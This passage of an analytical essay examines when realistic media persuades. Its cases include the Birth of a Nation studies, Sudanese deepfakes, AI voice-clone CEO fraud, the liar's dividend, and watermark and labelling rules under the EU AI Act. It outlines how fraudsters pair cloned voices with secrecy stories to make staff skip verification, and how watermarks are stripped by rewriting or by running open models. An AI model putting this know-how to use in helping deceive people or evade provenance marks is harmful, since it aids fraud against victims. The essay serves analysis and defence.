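The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the film had no effect. Ang describes both increases in violence as roughly fourfold, but they are based on very few events. Ang counted months as five-week periods, so the estimate for lynchings is 621 × 5 × 0.0011, or between three and four extra lynchings nationwide in the first month, and the estimate for riots is one extra riot. Only 15 of the counties that screened the film had a lynching or riot in the following year.

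Ang also reassigned the arrival dates at random 500 times. Only two reshuffles produced a first-month increase in lynchings as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For riots, 7.4 per cent of reshuffles did, or 4.8 per cent if the real first-month figure is compared with reshuffled figures for later months. *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold even more tickets, was not followed by a similar rise in violence, so crowds leaving theatres probably don't explain the violence by themselves. The evidence that the film led to violence is therefore suggestive for lynchings and weak for riots.

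### How much of the Klan's growth was due to the film

The estimate for Klan chapters is statistically much stronger, but it depends on the assumption about theatres, which Ang tested in several ways. Counties whose first theatre opened after 1918, too late for most of the tour, were no more likely to have a Klan chapter than counties with no theatre. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film until the mid-1920s, having a theatre in 1914 did not predict a later chapter. Ang's assumption implies this result, but Kansas has only 105 counties, and a sample that small can easily miss a real link.

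Kansas also shows that the Klan could recruit very well without local screenings. Ang cites research that put Klan membership rates there, where the film was banned, 50 to 100 per cent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, where it was legal. The film could still have influenced recruitment in Kansas, since Kansans could have read about it or crossed the state line to see it, and the new Klan had copied its white robes and burning crosses from the film.

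Ang's estimate of 66 percentage points is also puzzlingly large. By 1930, 56 per cent of counties that had screened the film had hosted a Klan chapter, compared with 25 per cent of the others, a gap of 31 points. One explanation Ang gives is that newspapers did not mention some screenings, which would make the 31-point gap too small. Another is that distributors favoured wealthy towns, where the Klan would otherwise have been weaker because it recruited mostly from the lower middle class.

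Ang's later work casts doubt on the second explanation. In *Pure Americanism*, Ang and Chinoy (2026) collected about 126,000 names of Klansmen from 30 states and found that they were disproportionately prosperous. Police officers, public officials and doctors were especially common. If prosperous men were more likely to join, the distributors' preference for prosperous towns could have made the film look more influential than it was.

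In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate"*, the economist Robert Kaestner (2023) rejects Ang's conclusions altogether. He argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise from 1919 to 1924 and rapid fall from 1925 to 1927. He calls Ang's statistical analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and its claims misleading. Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, said it was finished too late for Ang to reply in the same issue and invited a reply for a later one. The March 2024 issue did not contain a reply.

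Kaestner's historical point and Ang's statistics partly concern different questions. A film that toured until 1919 could help explain why one county had a Klan chapter and another didn't, even though it can't explain why the Klan collapsed after 1925. Other causes clearly contributed too. In June 1920 the Klan set up a Propagation Department, and paid recruiters began signing up members for a $10 fee. By 1925 there were 1,047 chapters.

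The First World War also contributed to the Klan's growth. Ang and Chinoy reconstructed the draft lottery, which randomly made some men more likely to be called up. White men who entered the army because of the lottery were about twice as likely to join the Klan as similar men who stayed out because of it. Other men at the same address also became more likely to join, as did men in neighbourhoods where the lottery happened to draft more recruits. This is good evidence that membership spread through personal contact, because chance determined which addresses and neighbourhoods had more veterans. Unlike the two-step flow, it does not involve a media message.

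### A story that two hostile groups could accept

*Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the same tour also helped to reconcile white northerners and southerners fifty years after the Civil War. The film popularised the Lost Cause, a false account in which the South had fought for freedom rather than slavery and neither side had been wrong. It also portrayed Black Americans with political rights as a common enemy of both sides.

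Esposito and colleagues analysed more than 25 million newspaper pages and found that local papers used more patriotic and less divisive language after screenings. More men enlisted in the navy, and parents more often gave babies names associated with the other side. Racist language and discrimination against Black workers also increased. The effects appeared in both the North and the South.

The film therefore seems to have persuaded two groups with opposite loyalties by flattering both, which is canalisation on a national scale. But the two studies are not fully independent, because the teams shared screening data and Esposito and colleagues also used the distribution of another film, *The Million Dollar Mystery*, to predict where *The Birth of a Nation* would play. Both studies would be wrong if towns that attracted popular films early were already changing in ways that other towns weren't.

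Local attitudes seem to have mattered more for violence than for Klan membership. The counties that had a lynching or riot after the film were more often in the former Confederacy and had more past racial violence. Ang suspects that the film helped people who were already racist act together. Its estimated effect on Klan chapters was similar in counties with and without a history of racial violence. By the 1960s, however, the effect on Klan activity persisted only in counties with historically high levels of racial violence, support for the Democrats and religious participation.

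The film's effect on the 1920s Klan also seemed larger where fewer people belonged to religious organisations. Ang suggests that the film replaced the social networks that usually help a movement organise, which would be a surprising exception to Lazarsfeld and Merton's third condition. However, the estimated increase in these counties is 101 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. The effect there may well be larger than elsewhere, but the estimate is too crude to show by how much.

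### Film, publicity and recruiters arrived together

All three of Lazarsfeld and Merton's conditions were largely present during the tour. Esposito and colleagues note that audiences had few other sources to counter the film's version of history. The film drew on existing prejudice and a wish for reunion. Audiences also had personal contact, because they watched in cheering crowds and the Klan used screenings to recruit. William J. Simmons founded the new Klan in November 1915, just before the film opened in Atlanta. He placed recruiting advertisements next to the film's showtimes and marched to the premiere with his followers. *White Robes, Silver Screens* describes how the Klan kept using the film in the 1920s, sometimes arranging its own screenings.

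The county estimates measure the combined effect of the film, its orchestra, its advertising and the arguments around it, and in some places a Klan recruiter as well. The classroom test helps a little to separate these, because the film changed pupils' attitudes without a recruiter present. But a less favourable score on a questionnaire is very different from joining the Klan.

The tour can't show how much realism mattered, either, because nobody deliberately sent some counties a stage play with the same plot and recruiters for comparison. Viewers knew they were watching a performance, and Griffith used a white actor in blackface for one of the main Black characters. But they may have thought that it represented real history. Griffith reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a factual error.

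### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, shows how existing loyalties can affect reactions to AI media. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compared the most-liked comments under two posts on X. In March 2024, Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a genuine but embarrassing leaked recording as an AI fake.

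Most comments on both posts expressed distrust. Of the 106 comments on Gould's post, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent trust. Of the 105 on Ardol's, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust and 1.9 per cent trust. Mohamed then sorted the reasons in the distrustful comments, allowing up to three per comment.

| Reason for distrusting Gould's post | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 37.0% |
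| Factual errors or inconsistencies | 19.2% |
| Accepts the recording but rejects Gould's interpretation | 16.4% |
| Support for al-Burhan | 15.1% |
| Use of AI | 10.3% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Mohamed concludes that people rejected the fake mainly because of who had posted it and which side they supported, and that few detected it was fake. The third row suggests that the recording was also more convincing than the headline figure indicates. The percentages fit a total of 146 reasons, so 24 comments that Mohamed classed as distrustful treated the recording as genuine. Together with the 10 trusting comments, 34 of 106, or about a third, accepted the recording or at least the story around it. One commenter gave military reasons for defending al-Burhan's apparent order to occupy buildings. The deepfake convinced people like this that the words were al-Burhan's, but it did not turn them against him.

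The most common reason for distrusting Ardol's post, at 35.2 per cent, was that the recording could not be AI. Some commenters pointed out that the software of the time could not produce its overlapping voices and local slang. Technical judgement therefore mattered more here than with Gould's post, although Ardol's poor reputation also contributed to the distrust.

The study is small and can't fully separate allegiance from accuracy. Both posts were deceptive, so commenters who distrusted everything would have been right both times. The most-liked comments also overrepresent popular opinions, and people who believed a post may have seen no reason to comment. A stronger test would include true and false posts from both sides of the war and record each person's loyalties beforehand.

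### When the audience spreads the propaganda

In what researchers call participatory propaganda, the audience helps make and distribute the material. *Postdigital Propaganda* (2026), a dissertation on TikTok, describes soldiers performing comic sketches, fans re-editing old television footage of politicians, and AI-generated pictures of babies riding eagles. Little of this material makes a claim that a fact-checker could test. The dissertation finds that the feeling a video conveyed consistently determined how widely it spread, regardless of its factual content.

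A fan who remixes a clip resembles one of Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders, who pick up a message and pass it on in a form their own circle will like. A viewer may also trust the fan more than an official campaign. But TikTok's recommendation system has weakened the two-step flow, because it can show a video to millions of people whose past behaviour suggests they will enjoy it, without any friend passing it on. The system may still favour agreeable material, so it could replace the opinion leader as a distributor without supplying the trust or discussion that made personal contact persuasive. The dissertation studied how videos spread and did not measure whether they changed opinions.

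Counts of AI use in elections also suggest that much of this material is aimed at supporters. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in half of the 78 cases they reviewed from 2024, and thought the deceptive cases would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. Video tools have improved greatly since then, so their review is now a historical baseline. Research on Germany's 2025 campaign found synthetic images used to mobilise support. Outside elections, Mohamed reports that AI fakes in Sudan were still rare compared with false text and footage taken out of context.

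Such counts are poor evidence about persuasion because they give a fake with fifty viewers the same weight as one with fifty million. They can show that campaigns often use AI openly, but one successful deception could matter more than all the harmless cases combined.

### Whether a better fake could overcome allegiance

People who stress realism can reasonably reply to the evidence from Sudan that allegiance may decide reactions only while fakes are easy to doubt, and that a convincing fake may also persuade people with no loyalty to either side. Mohamed similarly warns that the public's apparent resistance gives a "misleading sense of safety" because it depends more on political disagreement than on skill at spotting fakes.

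Some invented figures show why this could be true. Three viewers see a recording of a politician ordering a crime. Before watching, a supporter gives the accusation a 5 per cent chance of being true, a neutral viewer 30 per cent and an opponent 80 per cent. A viewer who thinks such a recording is twice as likely to appear if the crime happened as if it didn't should double the odds. One who thinks such recordings are much harder to fake might multiply the odds by 20.

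| Viewer | Before watching | After a doubtful recording (odds × 2) | After a convincing recording (odds × 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 5% | 10% | 51% |
| Neutral | 30% | 46% | 90% |
| Opponent | 80% | 89% | 99% |

The doubtful recording slightly widens the gap between supporter and opponent, from 75 points to 79. The convincing one leaves even the supporter unsure, and it raises the neutral viewer's belief by 44 points more than the doubtful one does. If people reason this way, realism matters most to those who have not already made up their minds out of allegiance. Real supporters might be more stubborn, though, or might excuse the crime, as some of al-Burhan's supporters did.

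This advantage may not last, because a recording is strong evidence only if viewers think it would be hard to fake. Once they know that anyone can make a perfect fake, they should multiply the odds by little more than one, which leaves all three viewers in the table close to their starting beliefs. Better fakes could therefore make realism more persuasive for a while, but later lead viewers to judge even genuine recordings by allegiance.

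Something similar happened in Sudan with few deepfakes. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed later videos of him as AI fakes, or said they showed a twin or a humanoid robot. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour. Mohamed reports that, of the 378 respondents who had since seen a video of Hemedti, just over half believed it was real and 47.4 per cent distrusted it or were unsure.

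## Harms that do depend on realism

In the experiments on attitudes, a fake could do damage among people who doubted it, and sometimes among people who accepted that it was fake. Other harms depend almost entirely on whether the fake convinces the person who has to act. For example, an accountant who learns in time that the chief executive's voice on the phone is a clone sends no money. In the earlier model, *b* is close to zero for these harms.

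### A familiar voice asking for money

Impersonation fraud works only if someone who can make a payment, such as an employee or a worried relative, believes that a particular person is asking for it. The belief has to last until the money can no longer be recovered, which may be only hours later.

In the largest recent case, US prosecutors say that three people used AI to impersonate executives and took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. The reported losses include about $11.5 million from a British technology company, $5.2 million from a Florida pet food company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system (Heaton, 2026, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*).

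The alleged method combined a lifelike voice with a story. As Heaton describes it, someone who sounds like the boss tells an employee about a confidential deal and says that the firm's lawyers will be in touch. A supposed lawyer then calls with the bank details. The boss and the lawyer give the request authority, the deal makes it urgent, and the secrecy stops the employee from asking a colleague. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa (2026) describes the fake lawyer's best line as the one that gives the employee a reason not to ask anyone.

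The first voice needs more realism than the second because it has to match one the employee may know well, while the second only has to sound like a lawyer. In *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports another case from 2026, in which an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

Official figures suggest that criminals often don't need cloned voices. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Business email compromise, in the table below, means tricking a business into sending a payment to the wrong account, often by posing as an executive, supplier or lawyer.

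| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | $122m | $2.9m | 2.4% |

"Distress" calls, in which criminals often clone the voice of a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

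The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, so these figures aren't counts of deepfakes. A complaint could involve messages written by a chatbot or a bogus scheme to invest in AI companies. The investment figure combines fake celebrity endorsements with AI-written conversations, so we can't use it to separate the effect of realism from that of personalised text that is easy to produce. The figures also miss victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic and so don't mention AI. The $129 million in the New York case is more than four times the 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise, although it covers about three years and some of the victims were abroad.

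Even if AI's true share of losses from business email compromise were ten times as high, about 90 per cent of those losses would not involve AI. The fraud always requires a false belief about who is making the request, but an email with the right name and signature can create that belief. A cloned voice probably matters most against staff who have learned to distrust emails and would otherwise phone the boss to check.

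### Health adverts that made little effort to look real

Some of the most visible AI advertising of 2026 did not use lifelike images. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes an advert for herbal supplements in which a cartoon landscaper sings that a billionaire heir's wife told him her family's secret of longevity. Creative Bloq's *Those notorious tai chi walking ads show AI is helping scammers* reports thousands of versions of adverts for "tai chi walking", some claiming that an 80-year-old who had never exercised could soon have the body of a muscular, AI-generated guru.

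Creative Bloq argues that the tai chi adverts' poor quality helps the advertiser by putting off sceptics, who would waste its money. Suppose, for illustration, that each click costs the advertiser $1 and each customer who doesn't demand a refund brings in $40. If a believable advert gets 1,000 clicks and 30 such customers, it makes a profit of $200. If an absurd one gets 300 clicks and 20 such customers, it makes $500. Nobody has published figures that test this for the tai chi adverts, and the makers may just not have bothered to improve them.

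Calfkicker, a martial arts site, links many of these adverts to a fitness app called MadMuscles. In June 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the businesses behind it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes what happens when a customer clicks on a tai chi advert. The customer answers a quiz, receives a supposedly personal plan and sees a discount wheel that always lands on the biggest discount. A ten-minute countdown then begins. The payment form shows a price such as $15.19 for four weeks, but the subscription's renewal price of $39.99 a month appears in small print on the previous page.

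The company's three fitness apps took more than $32.7 million from American customers through PayPal between January 2023 and June 2025. That total covers every kind of advert, so it doesn't show how much the artificial-looking adverts earned. The FTC obtained a temporary halt to the business, and the court has not yet decided the case.

The allegation is about hidden charges and false promises rather than fake pictures. For the alleged deception to work, customers have to believe that the exercises work and that they will be charged the price on the form. They can believe both while knowing that the guru is a cartoon. Most of these customers could already see what a "made with AI" label would disclose.

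Other health adverts depend more on looking real. Marketing Magazine quotes a viewer who could see how one AI-generated woman would draw people in "because she looks real". It also describes avatars posing as doctors with fake diplomas on the wall. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* quotes advice to use a 50-year-old avatar when selling health products to a 50-year-old. In Beijing, a company faked a video of a well-known television host to sell fish oil, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025). The endorsement loses most of its persuasive power once viewers know the host never gave it.

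Sometimes the picture is the only evidence that a product exists. *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026) describes AI-made video adverts for heated robes styled after Disney gowns. The adverts claimed that H&M stocked the robes, but it does not sell them. One buyer never received the robe she ordered, and people who order such products often get something small and flimsy instead. In an October 2026 survey, 43 per cent of Americans said that AI-generated adverts had duped them. Respondents may have been wrong about which adverts used AI, but shoppers would be unlikely to order the robe if they knew it existed only in a video.

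### Recordings that serve as proof

Fabricated evidence works only if a judge, an employer or an editor believes it is genuine until their decision becomes hard to undo. In January 2024, a recording spread in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. Three months later, police arrested the school's athletic director and accused him of making the recording with AI.

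The recording was the only evidence against the principal. An anonymous letter accusing him of making the same remarks might have led to an inquiry, but few people would have treated it as proof. The recording also persuaded the public, and an employer can lift a suspension more easily than it can restore someone's reputation.

Courts have more time to examine evidence. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake as a witness's testimony. The judge noticed a flat voice and repeated facial expressions, among other signs, but newer software leaves fewer of these clues.

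Courts can also ask who made a recording, on what device and who has had it since, so a flawless file is not enough if nobody can account for it. A newsroom with an anonymous clip and an hour until its deadline has less protection because it may not be able to get those answers. The same questions help identify real footage that has been falsely described.

Juries are a partial exception to the idea that exposing a fake removes its harm. Experiments on flagged deepfakes suggest that a faked confession would keep some of its influence on jurors who watched it and were then told it was fake. A judge can avoid this problem by excluding the recording before jurors see it.

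### False events in the hours before a correction

A fake bridge collapse or surrender can do damage within hours, even if everyone later accepts the correction. On the night of December 3, 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire in northern England. An apparently AI-generated picture of severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster then appeared online. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of the picture at about 00:30 and stopped trains while it inspected the bridge. The line fully reopened at about 02:00, and the hoax delayed 32 trains.

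Network Rail didn't have to be convinced that the bridge was damaged. A railway should stop its trains if

*q* × *L* > *D*

where *q* is the chance of real damage, *L* the cost of an accident and *D* the cost of a delay. If an accident would cost £50 million and a delay £100,000, both invented figures, stopping is right at any chance above 0.2 per cent. The picture only had to look real enough that nobody could dismiss it, and the earthquake had already made damage plausible. A convincing phone call might have stopped the trains as well.

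When an accountant receives a payment request that seems to come from the boss, a wrong payment may cost millions, while ringing the boss back takes a few minutes. Only near certainty that the request is real would justify paying without checking. In these frauds, lifelike media makes the request more convincing, and the criminals' story about a secret, urgent deal makes checking seem much more harmful than it is. Improving either could therefore make up for some weakness in the other.

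Markets react faster still. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a fall of up to about 0.3 per cent in the American S&P 500 share index, which recovered within minutes. The fall was tiny, but anyone who sold at the bottom lost money permanently. In a military crisis, a commander might also have only minutes to decide, and a wrong decision could have far worse consequences.

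The damage a fake does to a reputation may mostly fade within a week, as it did after the fake Pelosi speech, but that is too late for a candidate if voters saw the fake just before an election. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

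Election-eve fakes depend on realism to different degrees. A false notice that a polling station has closed works only if voters believe it, but a plain text message could deliver it as well as a video. A video that makes a candidate look ridiculous may lose the candidate votes even among people who know it is invented.

### Sexual images made without consent

Much of the harm from a fake sexual image falls on the person it depicts, and it can occur even if every viewer knows the image is fake. That person may feel humiliated or unsafe because others have put their face on an invented body. This is not persuasive harm, since it does not require anyone's beliefs to change.

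In these cases, a photorealistic image can do harm even when viewers know it isn't a real photograph, so proving that it is fake leaves much of the injury in place. The image usually has to resemble the person closely to do this harm, and a lifelike one may well be more distressing than a crude drawing.

Some of the harm depends on people believing the image is real. An employer might dismiss a teacher, or a family might reject a daughter, because they think the image is genuine. Exposing the fake before they act could prevent that, although some people might treat the person differently anyway. Exposing the fake once may not be enough, because the image can resurface years later and deceive a new employer who never saw the correction.

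Extortion depends on what the victim expects other people to believe. A teenager who pays to stop a fake image from reaching classmates knows it is fake, but the threat works because the classmates might not know, or might share it anyway.

The FBI's figures give little idea of the scale of this harm. Extortion was the second most common crime in complaints that mentioned AI, with 1,764 complaints but only $2.9 million in reported losses. The report doesn't separate fake sexual images from other threats, and financial loss is a poor measure of the harm they do. The FBI also received 355 AI-related complaints of all kinds from people aged 17 or younger, but many children presumably tell nobody.

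### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes can also help guilty people avoid the consequences of a genuine recording by claiming that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. It doesn't require an actual deepfake of the event, only an audience that knows one could exist.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about one of four real political scandals and then saw an invented response from the politician. Some responses suggested that nobody could tell what was true any more. Others tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for making the story up.

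When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician across party lines. Lying also worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denials were largely ineffective when participants watched the scandal on video. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the support gained from a false denial.

The difference between text and video supports the view that realism matters. Participants seem to have treated a recording as evidence that a politician couldn't easily dismiss, as Rini's idea of an epistemic backstop would predict. But the video result is less precise, because only two of the five experiments used video, with 3,467 participants compared with 11,820 for text. If the researchers divided both samples in the same way, the margin of error for video would be nearly twice as wide, and they could miss a small dividend.

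The experiments may also understate the danger outside the laboratory, because many people only read or hear about a scandalous video. The result for text may be a better guide to how they respond.

The protection that video gives may not last either. In a May 2024 summary, Schiff and colleagues qualified their result for deepfake claims with the word "currently". Synthetic video has improved greatly since then, and denials should become more plausible as people learn what the software can do.

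Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) considered the earlier evidence on audiovisual material inconclusive. They showed participants a video of one of two potential scandals, followed by either the politician's false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. Participants then judged the politician's ability to lead and how far the video had been manipulated. Asking both questions helps show whether a denial works by casting doubt on the recording. But an apology admits fault, so a difference between the two groups could arise because the apology hurt the politician as well as because the lie helped. Adding a third group that heard no response would separate these effects.

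In Sudan, Mubarak Ardol gained little by dismissing a genuine leaked recording as AI, and some commenters replied that 2023 software could not have made it. That argument will be much harder to make today. Party loyalty can also lead people to dismiss real recordings that no one has denied, as Americans in the experiment by Barari and colleagues did with videos of scandals in their own party.

### When realism matters most

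Realism matters most when a single decision by one person or institution depends on whether a recording is genuine. In such cases, they would act differently if they knew the recording was fake, and they have neither other evidence nor time to look for it. A court with a single unexplained recording closely fits this description, as does a shopper who has seen a robe only in an advert. The tai chi customer doesn't, because the decision to pay rests on a promise and a misleading price.

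## Where misuse mitigations act and what they can be expected to reduce

Some mitigations help people judge whether a recording is genuine, some make a story or an argument less convincing, and others reduce how many people see a message, how often they see it, or how many speakers seem to agree with it. An employee who calls the real chief executive before sending money will expose a cloned voice, however good the clone is. Checking authenticity does not make the Lego animation of Donald Trump less persuasive, because hardly anyone takes it for a recording.

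### A label compared with a smaller audience

The earlier model shows how much the choice of mitigation can matter. Its better fake fooled a share *p* = 0.6 of viewers. It shifted their attitudes by *a* = 5 points and other viewers' attitudes by *b* = 3, for an average of 4.2. If a label lowered *p* to 0.2 and changed nothing else, the average shift would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 points, about 19 per cent lower. Halving the number of viewers instead would leave the average at 4.2 points but halve the total shift across all viewers.

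For fraud, *b* is zero, because people who see through the fake don't pay. The same label then cuts the average effect by 67 per cent, from 3.0 to 1.0. The experiments on flagged confessions suggested that *b* might be around 30 per cent of *a*, which falls between these two cases.

| | Opinion, *b* = 3 | Flagged confession, *b* = 1.5 | Fraud, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift without a label | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
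| Average shift with a label | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Reduction in total effect from the label | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Reduction in total effect from halving the audience | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On these figures, the label does more good than halving the audience only if *b* is less than a sixth of *a*.

The calculation assumes that every copy carries the label and every viewer notices it. If the label reaches only half of the viewers, its benefit halves. Criminals also have no reason to attach one. A reliable warning at the moment of payment could therefore achieve the 67 per cent, but a labelling law will achieve much less against fraud.

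Halving the audience may also reduce persuasion by more or less than the table suggests. If a platform's limits mainly keep a message from undecided people, persuasion could fall by more than half, because the remaining viewers already agreed. A label may also shrink the audience. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated.

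### How checks on origin work and fail

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. It can consist of tiny changes to an image's pixels or, in text, a slight bias in the choice of words. A language model usually has several suitable options for the next word, and a watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured words. Uuk describes Anthropic's version for its Claude models, which adds no hidden characters and cannot identify the user.

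Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts. Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of the words in ordinary text happen to be ones the watermark favours, and that watermarking raises this share to 60 per cent. In a text of *n* words, the expected excess of favoured words is 0.1*n* and the standard deviation due to chance is 0.5√*n*, so the excess is 0.2√*n* standard deviations. For 50 words this is 1.4, which about one unmarked text in 13 would reach by chance. For 200 words it is 2.8, which only about one in 430 would reach. Favouring the chosen words more strongly would make the watermark detectable in a short text but could also make the text read badly.

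A watermark is good evidence that AI made something, but its absence proves very little. Rewriting a text with another model can remove its watermark, and heavy editing can damage an image's watermark. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the watermarking step.

A provenance record lets honest sources show where a file came from. A camera or editing program attaches the record and signs it cryptographically, so that people can detect later changes to the file. A screenshot of the file doesn't include the record, and even an intact record can't show that a caption is true.

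Forensic detectors look for traces of AI in files with no mark or record. Their usefulness depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine videos. It will flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine videos, so more than half of its alarms will be false. An editor can investigate each alarm, but a platform that automatically labels every flagged video would discredit a lot of genuine footage and help anyone who wants to dismiss a real but embarrassing recording as AI.

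With a call-back check, employees do not have to judge whether a voice or video is real. The employee who receives a payment request hangs up and calls the person back on a number the company already holds, and a second employee approves the payment. A more realistic clone does not help criminals pass this check, so they have to persuade employees to skip it, usually with a story about secrecy and a deadline. The check works best if nobody, including the chief executive, can waive it.

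### What European law requires in December 2026

The main law on labelling is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines distinguish providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally.

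| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark AI-made images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | Providers | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |

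The later date in the second row is a recent change. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, six days before the duties began. It gave providers of existing systems four more months to add machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that this grace period ended on December 2. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn.

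Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. On December 2 the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine for breaking that ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. A ban makes more sense than a label because much of the injury would remain even if the images were labelled.

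A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with the rules on marking and labelling. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers who sign it must normally mark output in at least two ways, such as a signed provenance record and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Ordinary text needs only one mark, and text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. Providers must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. Detecting AI content after its marks have been removed is optional because the available tools are not yet reliable enough.

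By November 18, 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI, Midjourney and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, and must show by other means that their measures are adequate.

### What the rules leave out

Under Article 50, an image, sound or video is a deepfake only if AI made or altered it, it resembles real or plausible people, places or events, and it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The guidelines state that photorealism makes this more likely but isn't decisive. Deployers must also consider the context and the likely audience, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead.

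An AI-made cartoon of a historical event falls outside the definition, so the Lego animation would presumably not need a visible label either. Obviously satirical or artistic works that contain deepfakes need only a discreet disclosure. Article 50 does not require a label on the crosses video or on an ordinary cheapfake, because neither was made with AI. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on manipulated media, however it was made, among the measures that very large platforms may use. Those labels could cover cheapfakes, but not an unaltered clip with a false caption.

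AI-written articles don't need the visible label if a competent person checks their substance, including the facts, and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This rule is sensible for newspapers, but it would let a campaign have AI write a persuasive argument, check it, sign it and publish it without a label. The 200-token limit also exempts many social media posts from watermarking. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI persuader to human speed, its replies averaged 51 words, about a third of that limit. A chatbot would still have to disclose that it was AI, and Paul, Weiss note that under the guidelines an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Operators of fake personas have strong reasons to ignore these disclosure rules, though honest companies will comply.

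A mark that only software can read may also never reach the viewer. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The duty to add a visible label partly answers this objection, but it doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes or to platforms that merely pass on other people's content. The European Commission strongly encourages these platforms to preserve the marks. The Article 50 duties are four months old, so their effect on deception is still unknown.

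### What labels change in experiments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, regardless of participants' age, education, party or experience with AI.

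That result makes sense if people were judging the argument. A reason for paying college athletes is no better or worse because a machine wrote it, whereas a recording of a confession loses most of its value as evidence if the confession never happened. In the model, *a* and *b* are about equal for messages that rely on argument. But the word "expert" may have made the AI label sound like a recommendation, and with about 530 people for each label, the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

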